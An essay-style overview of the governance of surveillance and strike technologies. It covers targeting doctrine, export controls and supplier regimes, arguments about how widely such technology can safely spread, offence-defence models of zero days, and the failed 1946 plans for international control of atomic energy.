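# Who should control transformative surveillance and strike technologies

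## What surveillance and strike technologies are, and what it means to control them

Surveillance technologies find, identify and track people or objects. They include reconnaissance satellites, street cameras with facial recognition and phone spyware. Strike technologies hit people or objects at a distance, physically or through computer networks. They include guided missiles, armed drones and software that breaks into and disables other people's computers. Armed forces define both categories broadly. The Royal Australian Air Force counts any systematic observation of air, sea, land, space or cyberspace as surveillance, whatever the instrument. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, a target can be a place, an object, a person or a group. The means need not be lethal, and a change in how people think or behave counts as an effect. The United States entered a reservation on this point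 and keeps a narrower definition of a target, which has to perform some function for an enemy.

Governments have argued over who should have such systems since the atomic bomb, and companies now face the question too, because they build and run much of the equipment. Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some are asking which country may own a system, others who gives the orders, and others what orders anyone may give.

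### From sensing to attack

A drone with a camera and a missile might circle over a road, looking for a target to strike. US military doctrine, in *JP 3-60* (2018), divides such an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

The camera picks up a moving vehicle, and the crew judge it worth a closer look (find). They train their sensors on it until they have confirmed what it is and located it accurately enough for the weapon (fix). They keep it in view (track); if they lose it, they have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again. The next step is deciding whether to strike, which the doctrine calls "target". Staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and a list of things the crew may not hit. They estimate the harm to bystanders and choose a weapon, and someone with authority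 approves the strike. The crew receive the order and fire (engage). The camera shows whether the missile hit, and after a clear miss the crew may get permission to fire again (assess).

Most of the legal and human limits on the strike apply at the "target" step, which can take a long time because staff have so much to settle. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the whole sequence alone. Finding and fixing then happen almost together, and *JP 3-60* allows for "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Armies want the sequence to be fast, and an obvious place to save time is the step at which somebody could refuse. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, is the extreme case, because any human judgement about the strike has to come before activation.

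The links need not sit on one machine. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the whole arrangement of sensors, data links, computers, commanders and weapons a "battle network". Early battle networks relied on scouts, couriers and flags. In recent decades, sensors have come to collect more data, the data travels faster, and an army gains more by processing it before its opponent does. Much of that change came from civilian industry's cheap sensors, satellite and mobile networks, machine learning, and commercial data centres far larger than anything the US military owns.

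The parts of a surveillance and strike chain can belong to different owners. One private firm may supply the satellite picture, another the data link, and a third the software that counts vehicles in the picture. A part that few others could supply is a chokepoint, an input or service whose supplier can deny it to others.

The chain can also end without an explosion. In *Mass Surveillance, Drones, and Unconventional Warfare* (2015), the security scholar Armin Krishnan cites press reports, based on leaked documents, that describe how the US National Security Agency located a suspected militant's SIM card or handset so that US forces could kill or capture whoever was carrying it. The surveillance was the same whether the aim was to kill or capture. In domestic use the chain more often ends in an arrest, and in a computer network it ends in code sent to a machine that the attacker has found,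 identified and chosen.

### When the advantage is transformative

A surveillance or strike technology is transformative if it gives its holder a large advantage over other states or over the holder's own population. The idea that such technologies could give a large military advantage dates back to at least 1984. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, expected new non-nuclear weapons to make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive, bringing their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defence think tank. Soviet theorists called the combination of sensors, control systems and precise weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex".

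Two US Army officers, Zackery Spear and Michael Culler, took up the term in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They write that in a fight between unequal sides, "if the enemy has reconnaissance-strike complexes and you do not, you die." They point to the six-week war of 2020, in which Azerbaijan sent old aircraft ahead to draw fire from Armenia's outdated air defences, then located and destroyed the batteries that fired. Azerbaijan could then watch and hit Armenian ground forces continuously.

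*A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) gives good reasons to discount the grander predictions about these technologies. It points out that precision munitions rose from 8 percent of what US forces fired in the Gulf War to 68 percent in the Iraq War of 2003, without a matching record of victories. Years of targeting on an industrial scale in Afghanistan did not stop the insurgents from retaking the country. It argues that armies have confused efficiency at hitting targets with success in war. This objection does not refute the more modest claim that a side which can find and hit its opponents at will has a large advantage over one which cannot, even if the advantage does not decide the war. The objection is also weaker inside a country, where the people being watched usually have no army and the holder of the technology needs only to know who is organising against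 it.

How much an advantage matters to everyone else depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. If attacking is much easier, each new holder is a new danger, and its neighbours have to rely on its restraint or on their own ability to retaliate. The technology can spread with less harm if defending is easier.

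Whether a weapon favours attack or defence is hard to tell from the equipment alone. Spear and Culler write that in Ukraine, drone units and artillery destroy Russian armoured vehicles three to six kilometres short of the front line, and both armies have gone back to assaults on foot. In the fight for ground, small drones have favoured the defender. But the same class of weapon favours the attacker behind the front, because it lets a battalion hit supply lines and vehicles roughly 20 to 100 kilometres away, which used to take a much larger formation. The balance also depends on who else has the weapon. Armenia had poor defences against a reconnaissance-strike complex and lost its air cover, while in Ukraine both sides have such a complex and neither advances far.

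### Holders, and who commands them

The holder of a technology is whoever can decide that it is used: a state, an agency, a company, a group or a person. The holder matters because very little in the equipment limits its purpose. A camera network that can pick out a man carrying a bomb into a station can also pick out the organisers of a march. European export law's term for the second kind of use is "internal repression", which includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) state that monitoring activists, journalists or political figures may lead to intimidation, detention, torture or killing.

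Krishnan goes further. He thinks the United States was building a single global architecture for counter-insurgency abroad and for unrest at home, with "total population control" as its goal. The claim about motive is contentious, and some of the hardware he describes was still at the design stage, including a high-altitude airship that had already lost funding. His narrower observation is harder to dispute. He writes that the new capability came from combining drones, which already existed, with satellites, surveillance data and precise munitions, and that a government that has built such a system to use against insurgents can turn much of it on its own citizens.

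It helps to distinguish which state or group holds a technology from who commands it within that state or group. A treaty might limit a weapon to a few governments without affecting whether a president, a general or a secret police chief gives the order to use it. A constitution that carefully divides command among ministers, courts and a legislature might still not reassure neighboring countries. Command can also move while the holder stays the same. *JP 3-60* recommends placing authority at lower levels when a target may soon disappear, so that the people with the best information can act without waiting for headquarters.

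A supplier can have considerable control over a weapon without being its holder. A company whose satellites carry a drone's data link usually cannot order a strike, so it is not a holder of the drone, but it may be able to veto strikes.

### Possession, use and dual use

Control of possession means deciding who may have a technology, and control of use means deciding what its holders may do with it. A rule that only five states may own a missile controls possession, while a rule that nobody may fire it at a hospital controls use. The two kinds of rule fail in different ways. Inspectors can count missiles, and a state that never had one cannot misuse it, but a rule on possession doesn't limit what the permitted holders do. A rule on use applies to every holder, but enforcing it requires finding out what the holder did, often after the harm and often from the holder's own records.

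The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) controls exports both by what an item is and by how the buyer may use it. Exporters need a licence for anything on a common list, whatever the buyer intends. They may also need one for unlisted items if the authorities tell them that the buyer may intend the items for weapons of mass destruction, for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo or, in the case of surveillance tools, for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Even when the test is intended use, the licence decides only whether the buyer may have the goods. An official has to forecast what the buyer will do, and by the time the forecast proves wrong the goods are abroad. Officials also rely on the exporter, which has to report a planned sale of unlisted surveillance tools if it is aware of an abusive purpose. According to the Council of the European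 Union, being aware means having positive knowledge. Knowing that abuse is merely possible is not enough, although the exporter must have taken steps to find out.

Lists and licences are complicated by the fact that much of what goes into these systems is dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or coercive uses. The European list includes computers, telecommunications, lasers, navigation equipment and many other things that hospitals, airlines and farmers buy. Refusing all such sales would cost a great deal and would mostly affect buyers who meant no harm.

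It is also hard to say at what point a technology becomes dangerous. The Council's guidelines exclude ordinary video cameras from the definition of a cyber-surveillance item because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. But a system that combines the same cameras with artificial intelligence to analyse the images may fall within the definition.

Possession of software is even harder to control, because software costs almost nothing to copy. AI developers can release a model as open-weight or restrict access to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Under restricted access, the developer releases a model or a feature only to selected users. If the developer also keeps the model on its own servers,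 it can watch for misuse and withdraw the service.

### The means of influence

The best-developed means of controlling these technologies is export control, which requires a state licence before listed goods, software or knowledge leave the country. Applicants must tell the authorities who will use the item, where and for what, and must keep records for five years, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary on the European Union's legal portal. A licence for a single foreign user lasts up to two years. Emailing software abroad counts as exporting it, and so does describing controlled technology over the telephone to someone abroad.

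One country's refusal to sell a technology achieves little if the buyer can get it from another. Exporting states therefore form supplier regimes, which are informal agreements to apply the same export controls. The European Parliament's *List of dual-use items* names four whose decisions contribute to the European list: the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods). The list also implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that legally binds its members.

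| Means | How it works | What it mainly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The developer hides how to build the technology, or that it exists | Possession |
| Export licence | A state approves or refuses sales abroad | Possession, with an eye to use |
| Supplier regime | Exporting states agree to control the same items | Possession |
| Denial of an input | A state or firm withholds a part, material or machine that few others make | Possession |
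| Service the owner can cut off | The owner runs the system and can disconnect a user | Use |
| Contract terms | The supplier sells on condition that the buyer avoid certain uses | Use |
| Domestic law | A state limits what its own agencies, firms and citizens may have or do | Both |
| Treaty | States bind themselves not to have a weapon, or not to use it in certain ways | Either or both |
| International ownership | A body of many states owns or runs the dangerous part | Possession |
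| Lawsuit | An injured party asks a court for damages or an order to stop | Use, usually after the harm |
| Sanction | A state bars or restricts dealings with a seller or a buyer | Both |

In practice, governments combine these controls. By 2024, the European Union had used sanctions in addition to its ordinary licensing to restrict sales of certain surveillance equipment to Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela.

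The means of controlling these technologies are very unevenly distributed. States can issue licences, sign treaties and impose sanctions, but those with little industry have few exports to withhold. A company can set contract terms, restrict access or cut off a service if its government allows it. A person who discovers spyware on her phone has none of these powers, but she can ask her government to act, or sue if she can identify a defendant and find a court that will hear her case.

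## Why such technology may be unsafe to share widely

Most of these means work by keeping a technology, or some uses of it, from somebody. This can leave an ally to fight without the technology, or a hospital with software that its owners cannot defend. Those who hold a technology back usually have one of four worries: one of many holders may do something terrible, rivals may catch up, the tool may stop working once others know how it works, or nobody can take back software or knowledge after publishing it. A government that talks about terrorists may be more worried about its rivals, so it helps to test each argument separately.

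### More holders, more chances of misuse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot un-invent a technology.

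Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom’s new paper)*, an online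 forum discussion, objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable, but grants that he does not claim this.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1:** mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about.
- **Type-2a:** powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so.
- **Type-2b:** a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up. His example is a much worse version of global warming.
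- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who are acting sensibly on what they know set off a disaster.

The argument against wide sharing rests mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities, where a technology makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups. Bostrom imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, found that a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs were easy to make, many people each destroying a city could together devastate civilisation. If any person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity, a large enough population will contain hundreds who do it.

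The harm from each use matters as much as the number of users. Bostrom considers a bomb with a yield of a few kilotons that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive in a world with that bomb. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Most surveillance and strike technologies do far less damage per use than either. Ten thousand owners of phone spyware could ruin many lives without coming near Bostrom's threshold, so by his argument, sharing spyware widely would lead to more abuse but not to the end of civilisation.

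Keeping a technology to a few holders also does not prevent a Type-2a vulnerability, which a surveillance technology could create. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s because each superpower could still retaliate after being struck, mainly from submarines the other could not find. Bostrom asks what would have happened if someone had found an easy way to track those submarines. Two holders would have been enough for a catastrophe, since each would have had reason to strike first.

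### Individuals as holders

In *Invisible Threats*, the legal scholar Gabriella Blum gives reasons to expect more violence from individuals as weapons get smaller. She imagines a business rival who sends a robotic spider into a man's shower. The spider takes a blood sample, matches his DNA, injects a poison and leaves, while the rival is on holiday in another country. Small robots are cheap enough to spread widely, and they let people attack from a distance and hide their identity. States can usually monitor, deter and bargain with each other, but doing so with individuals and small groups is much harder. In 2011, US authorities charged a 26-year-old man with plotting to fly GPS-guided drones full of explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol.

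Blum acknowledges that she concentrates on the threat and leaves out many possible defences. Surveillance and forensic science also make it harder to conceal violence. People do not need advanced weapons to kill on a large scale. In Rwanda, killers armed mostly with machetes murdered 800,000 people in 100 days.

Commentators have long described the materials for chemical and biological weapons as easy to get, yet there have been very few such attacks. This is the most awkward fact for Blum's case, and she raises it herself and admits that she has no good explanation. The weapons may be harder to make than the commentators think, or very few people may want to use them. Either would mean that each extra holder adds less danger than one would expect from the number of holders. But Blum expects drones to become far more common than chemical or biological weapons, which may weaken the aversion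 to using them.

### A worked example

The risk of catastrophe can rise sharply with the number of holders. Suppose, as an invented example, that each holder has a 0.1 percent chance each year of using a technology catastrophically, and that the holders act independently. The chance that at least one of *n* holders does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For nine holders, this is about 0.9 percent, or roughly one catastrophe every 110 years. For ten thousand, it is over 99.99 percent, with an average of ten catastrophes a year.

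The result depends heavily on the assumption that each of the ten thousand is as dangerous as each of the nine. If each of the ten thousand had a yearly chance of one in a million, the total would be about 1 percent a year, close to the figure for the nine. Nobody has measured these chances. An individual's could be higher or lower than a state's, because an individual has less power but may also have less to lose.

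The risk also depends on whether holders act independently. If all the holders responded to the same crisis, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year could fall towards 0.1 percent, but catastrophes would then happen many at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated, for example, if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. Holders also react to each other, since fear of retaliation may restrain them and fear of a first strike may make them more likely to attack.

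Restricting the technology to one holder creates a different danger. Suppose a single state has it, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that the state uses it against its own people. Over fifty years, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent.

Much of the contrast between 0.9 percent and 39 percent comes from comparing one year with fifty. Over fifty years, the nine holders in the first case would reach about 36 percent. The 39 percent also depends on giving the single holder a yearly chance of 1 percent, ten times that of each of the nine. At 0.1 percent a year, its fifty-year total would be about 5 percent. The calculation also keeps the 1 percent constant, but in practice the danger might be tiny for decades and then jump after a coup.

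The sum leaves out how long the repression lasts. A government that can identify everyone organising against it may be very hard to remove. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count AI-enabled surveillance among the possible causes of catastrophe because it could support authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people. The writer David Brin and the programmer Vitalik Buterin argue for wide sharing partly because they too fear a single all-seeing holder. But sharing among governments would not help the people being watched. If nine states had the technology, and each had a 1 percent yearly chance of turning it on its own citizens, each population would still face a 39 percent risk over fifty years.

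### An advantage disappears when rivals gain it

A state that gives a decisive weapon to its rival loses its advantage, even if the rival never misuses the weapon. Britain lost such an advantage without sharing its technology. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli describe in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) how Imperial Germany built a big-gun battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and challenged British superiority at sea.

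This is a good reason for the holder to keep a technology to itself, but it does not show that sharing would make the world less safe. The rival may be safer for having caught up. Nuclear history gives some support to both views. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, and after the Soviet Union ended it, the two countries built up arsenals that peaked at 70,000 warheads. But according to Bostrom, until both sides had a secure means of retaliation, American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis. Weapons that could survive an attack seem to have helped. Equality in weapons that an enemy could destroy on the ground would have given both sides a reason to strike first.

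The argument also barely applies to surveillance at home, because a government's power over its own citizens does not shrink when another government buys the same cameras. A state that exports such equipment gives up little advantage, so it has less reason to refuse the sale than it would with a missile. The people who would suffer from the sale live in the buyer's country and have no say in it.

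### Tools that depend on secrets

A "zero day" is a software flaw that its developers and users do not know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, exploited four zero days in Windows (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, 2019). Once developers learn of a flaw, they can repair it, and every attacker who relied on it loses access to the repaired machines. An agency that shares a zero day with ten allies has to trust all ten to keep it secret and to avoid getting caught using it. Some surveillance also depends on secrecy, because a suspect who learns that an agency is tracking his phone can leave it at home.

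Whether disclosing a software flaw makes people safer depends on who is told. If an agency that uses the flaw as a weapon tells the developers, it loses the weapon, and everyone who installs the fix is protected. If it tells another attacker, the weapon still works and both can use it. If it tells nobody, its own citizens keep using vulnerable software.

The harm an agency does by keeping a zero day secret depends on how often two searchers find the same flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found it too. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study at the time, published by the RAND Corporation in 2017, supported him without settling the question. If he is right, the agency is usually the only one that knows about the flaw, and its silence exposes the public to little extra risk. Automated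 searching could change that. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws as one another more often than human experts do. The agency would then have a stronger reason to tell the developers, because someone else would be more likely to find the flaw.

### Published knowledge is permanent, but ability spreads slowly

Releasing software such as an open-weight model is irreversible, so developers have a reason to wait when the effects of a release are uncertain. They can still publish it later, although any defenders who need it will have to go without it until then.

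Knowledge is also difficult to keep secret. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, Szilard has to persuade other physicists not to publish. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the dangerous idea. If a government banned nuclear research, expelled physicists would guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would find the answer for themselves. With the real bomb, secrecy could only delay the end of the US monopoly. Spies helped the Soviet Union, but Bostrom writes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

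A state can know how a weapon works without being able to build it. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that the best ones are now harder to copy, despite globalisation and better communications. Their cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany from 1890 to 1915 and China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Their argument challenges the general assumption among scholars that a rising state could close a military gap cheaply because the leading state had already paid for the research.

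Small errors can ruin a complex weapon. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the same two scholars point out that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They judged that China was behind in engines, aerospace software and stealth. Engineers learn much of the skill needed by practice and cannot fully explain it. In War on the Rocks, a national security website, the scholars quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

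This evidence weakens the fear that publishing an idea gives everyone the weapon, but it dates from 2018 and 2019 and covers some of the hardest machines to build. It also concerns copying weapons, which a buyer does not need to do. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) criticises Gilli and Gilli for saying little about the arms trade, and adds that states write treaties against proliferation because technical barriers alone are too low. Azerbaijan bought the drones it used against Armenia "cheaply and easily from Turkey and Israel", according to *The future of war is bizarre and terrifying*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion.

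Software is also risky to share because a copy of a program contains most of the skill that went into writing it. Whoever obtains it can skip the years of practice that an engine builder needs. AI may also lower the barrier to other weapons. Grey and Segerie warn that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what used to take teams of experts. Access to a stealth fighter will probably stay narrow for a long time with or without publication, while access to an attack program likely depends almost entirely on whether someone releases or leaks it.

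### What happens when both sides invest more

The main reply to the case against sharing is that defenders benefit from technology too. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the offence-defence balance changes when attacker and defender both invest more. They describe a conflict with a function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. In their models, doubling both investments changes that expected success a great deal, whereas it would have no effect if the balance were a fixed ratio.

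In one model of a ground invasion, the defender has to spread its forces along the whole front because it does not know where the attack will come. The attacker can concentrate at a few points, but it needs to outnumber the defender wherever it breaks through, and only a limited number of troops fit in one place.

The other model concerns zero days, which are flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses. Each side finds a random share of the N flaws in the same software. If the attacker's effort, A, and the defender's effort, D, are each no greater than N, the attacker can expect A × (N − D) / N zero days.

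The figures below come from putting equal investments into the two formulas. The front has ten points, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through, and each point fits at most one unit of force. The software has ten flaws.

| Investment by each side | Attacking force that breaks through | Zero days the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
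| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Extra investment helps the attacker at first because it provides more resources to exploit gaps in the defence. But the front has a limited number of points to attack, and the software has a limited number of flaws, so the defender eventually covers nearly all of them and leaves the attacker few openings. If defenders find every flaw, adding more attackers doesn't make an attack more likely to succeed, which would remove much of the danger of many actors having the technology.

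The zero-day model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that reasonable changes to the last two assumptions don't alter the basic mechanism. The first assumption is a more serious problem, because programmers keep writing software and adding new flaws. Defenders win in the long run only if they find most of the flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones.

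The pattern also fails for some weapons. In missile defence, each interceptor may miss, and interceptors get in each other's way if a defender launches too many. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred. The ship therefore takes more hits as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defensive drones might eventually saturate the air around a target, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they call this "far from certain".

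Even where defence eventually gains the advantage, the transition may be dangerous, and nobody can say exactly how far along that transition a given technology is. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states choosing how heavily to arm. In the model, both states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then takes many weapons and the wars that still break out are large. A technology that moves the balance only part of the way towards defence could therefore leave both states worse off.

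The reply also holds only if defenders invest in defense. A software company can search its own code with the same tools that attackers use, if it gets them in time. But when a government doubles its spending on watching its citizens, the citizens rarely have the money, equipment or legal freedom to double their spending on avoiding surveillance.

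## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

Spending more on defence offered little hope of protection against the atomic bomb. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no single nation could keep a monopoly on it. If they were right, the United States would soon be vulnerable to the weapon it had built. That December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy, and the US State Department needed a plan to present to it.

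Five consultants wrote the plan in about seven weeks. They were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency; and three executives, from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. Historians call their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee had appointed the five.

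### Why inspection of national plants looked hopeless

The consultants unanimously rejected the plan they had started from, in which every state would promise not to build bombs and would let foreign inspectors check. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve the same steps for much of the process, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner meant to do with the product.

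Barnard and his fellow consultants thought that no single checkpoint would be reliable enough, so inspectors would have to cover every stage from the mine onwards. One plant for enriching uranium (raising the share of the type used in bombs) would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that people with such skills would want a career in auditing. A state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

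### Owning the dangerous steps

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, so that it would learn of any new route to a bomb before a state did. Governments and firms could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors and some power stations.

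International ownership would have made cheating easier to detect. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have had to track the ore to check how it was used. Under the plan, only the international Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would have been a violation from the day it opened, whatever its stated purpose.

The plan depended on uranium being a chokepoint. It was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits occurred in relatively few places. If clay or iron had worked as well, the consultants would have thought the problem vastly harder. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) look for a similar chokepoint in the chips used to train AI.

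One of the weaker parts of the scheme was the plan for the Authority to lease power stations "denatured" fuel, treated so that it would not readily make a bomb. The consultants admitted that a state could reverse the treatment, and estimated that turning one power reactor's fuel into a few weapons might take two or three years. Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the negotiations, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), says that denaturing is not technically possible at all. That seems too strong for uranium, since most nuclear power stations now run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, but the objection is serious for plutonium.

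The other difficulty was that a government might seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that no state would gain a big lead by seizing those within its borders. But this would have put bomb-making plants in countries that had none.

### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. He kept international ownership of the most dangerous work but left more of the mining and refining to private firms. His largest change was to call for swift and certain penalties for violators, which the great powers could not veto in the UN Security Council. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the consultants had left out enforcement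 to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to start with disarmament.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | International authority | International authority, with more left to private firms | States |
| Early steps | Sharing of information in stages; control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | Ban on making or using atomic weapons |
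| When the US gives up its bombs | Late, at a date left open | Last | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Not mentioned | Swift, with no veto, and possibly by atomic attack | Under each state's own laws; the veto stays |

Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the veto over punishments for violations. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably not worth fighting for, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, with or without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to give it up.

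### The order-of-steps problem

The disagreement over who should go first was harder to settle, because each side had to give up something valuable before it could know whether the other would keep its word.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, considered the plan from the Soviet side. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of how far its research had progressed and of how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch's survey would make it reveal both at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue negotiating. If the deal then collapsed, the United States would still have its bombs and would know more about where to use them.

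Gromyko's sequence shifted the danger to the United States, which would destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had much assurance about what was happening inside the Soviet Union. American planners were counting on those bombs to make up for a much smaller army in Europe. If the Soviet Union then built a bomb in secret, it would have the larger army and the only atomic weapons.

A common remedy is to divide an exchange into small steps so that neither side risks much at once, and American officials tried this. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, suggested that countries share basic science first, then move on to inspections and industrial know-how, and leave the bombs until last. Acheson's committee also wanted to release secrets in stages. It estimated that the first release could shorten a five-year bomb program by as much as a year.

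Some of the concessions were hard to make in stages, though. A survey of Soviet mines that left out the best one would not have reassured the Americans, but a complete survey would have given them a list of targets. The United States could stop sharing secrets if the deal went wrong, but it could not take back those it had shared. Simultaneous exchange would not have helped much either, because the two sides were trading different things, and nobody could say how many bombs a map of Soviet mines was worth. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to Soviet leaders like a threat to their existence. Later research treats this conflict as a general obstacle to arms control.

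### The vote and the Soviet bomb

In December 1946, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan went no further. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, according to Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026).

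The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, to the surprise of most American planners. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build one. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97 percent of world output. Because the effort was secret, few people could question his forecast. Bush and the chemist James Conant had been much closer in 1944, when they advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

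While only the United States had atomic bombs, some Americans wanted to impose international control by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for the United States to threaten to drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where the plants were, and its public was tired of war.

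### Did either side mean it?

One explanation for the plan's failure is that the Americans blundered, and that better diplomacy might have saved it. Truman picked Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it, and he expected a long American nuclear monopoly because Groves had told him to. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt this explanation. They think the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it, including the order of steps, the quarrels over Europe and Iran, and weak support in both governments.

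Other historians doubt that either side wanted an agreement, and the evidence on Stalin is strong. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed foreign inspections on Soviet soil. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center article on documents from Stalin's papers, describes how he approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal in November 1946. This looks like a concession, but his foreign minister, Molotov, had suggested it because the Americans were attacking the proposal for leaving inspection out. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

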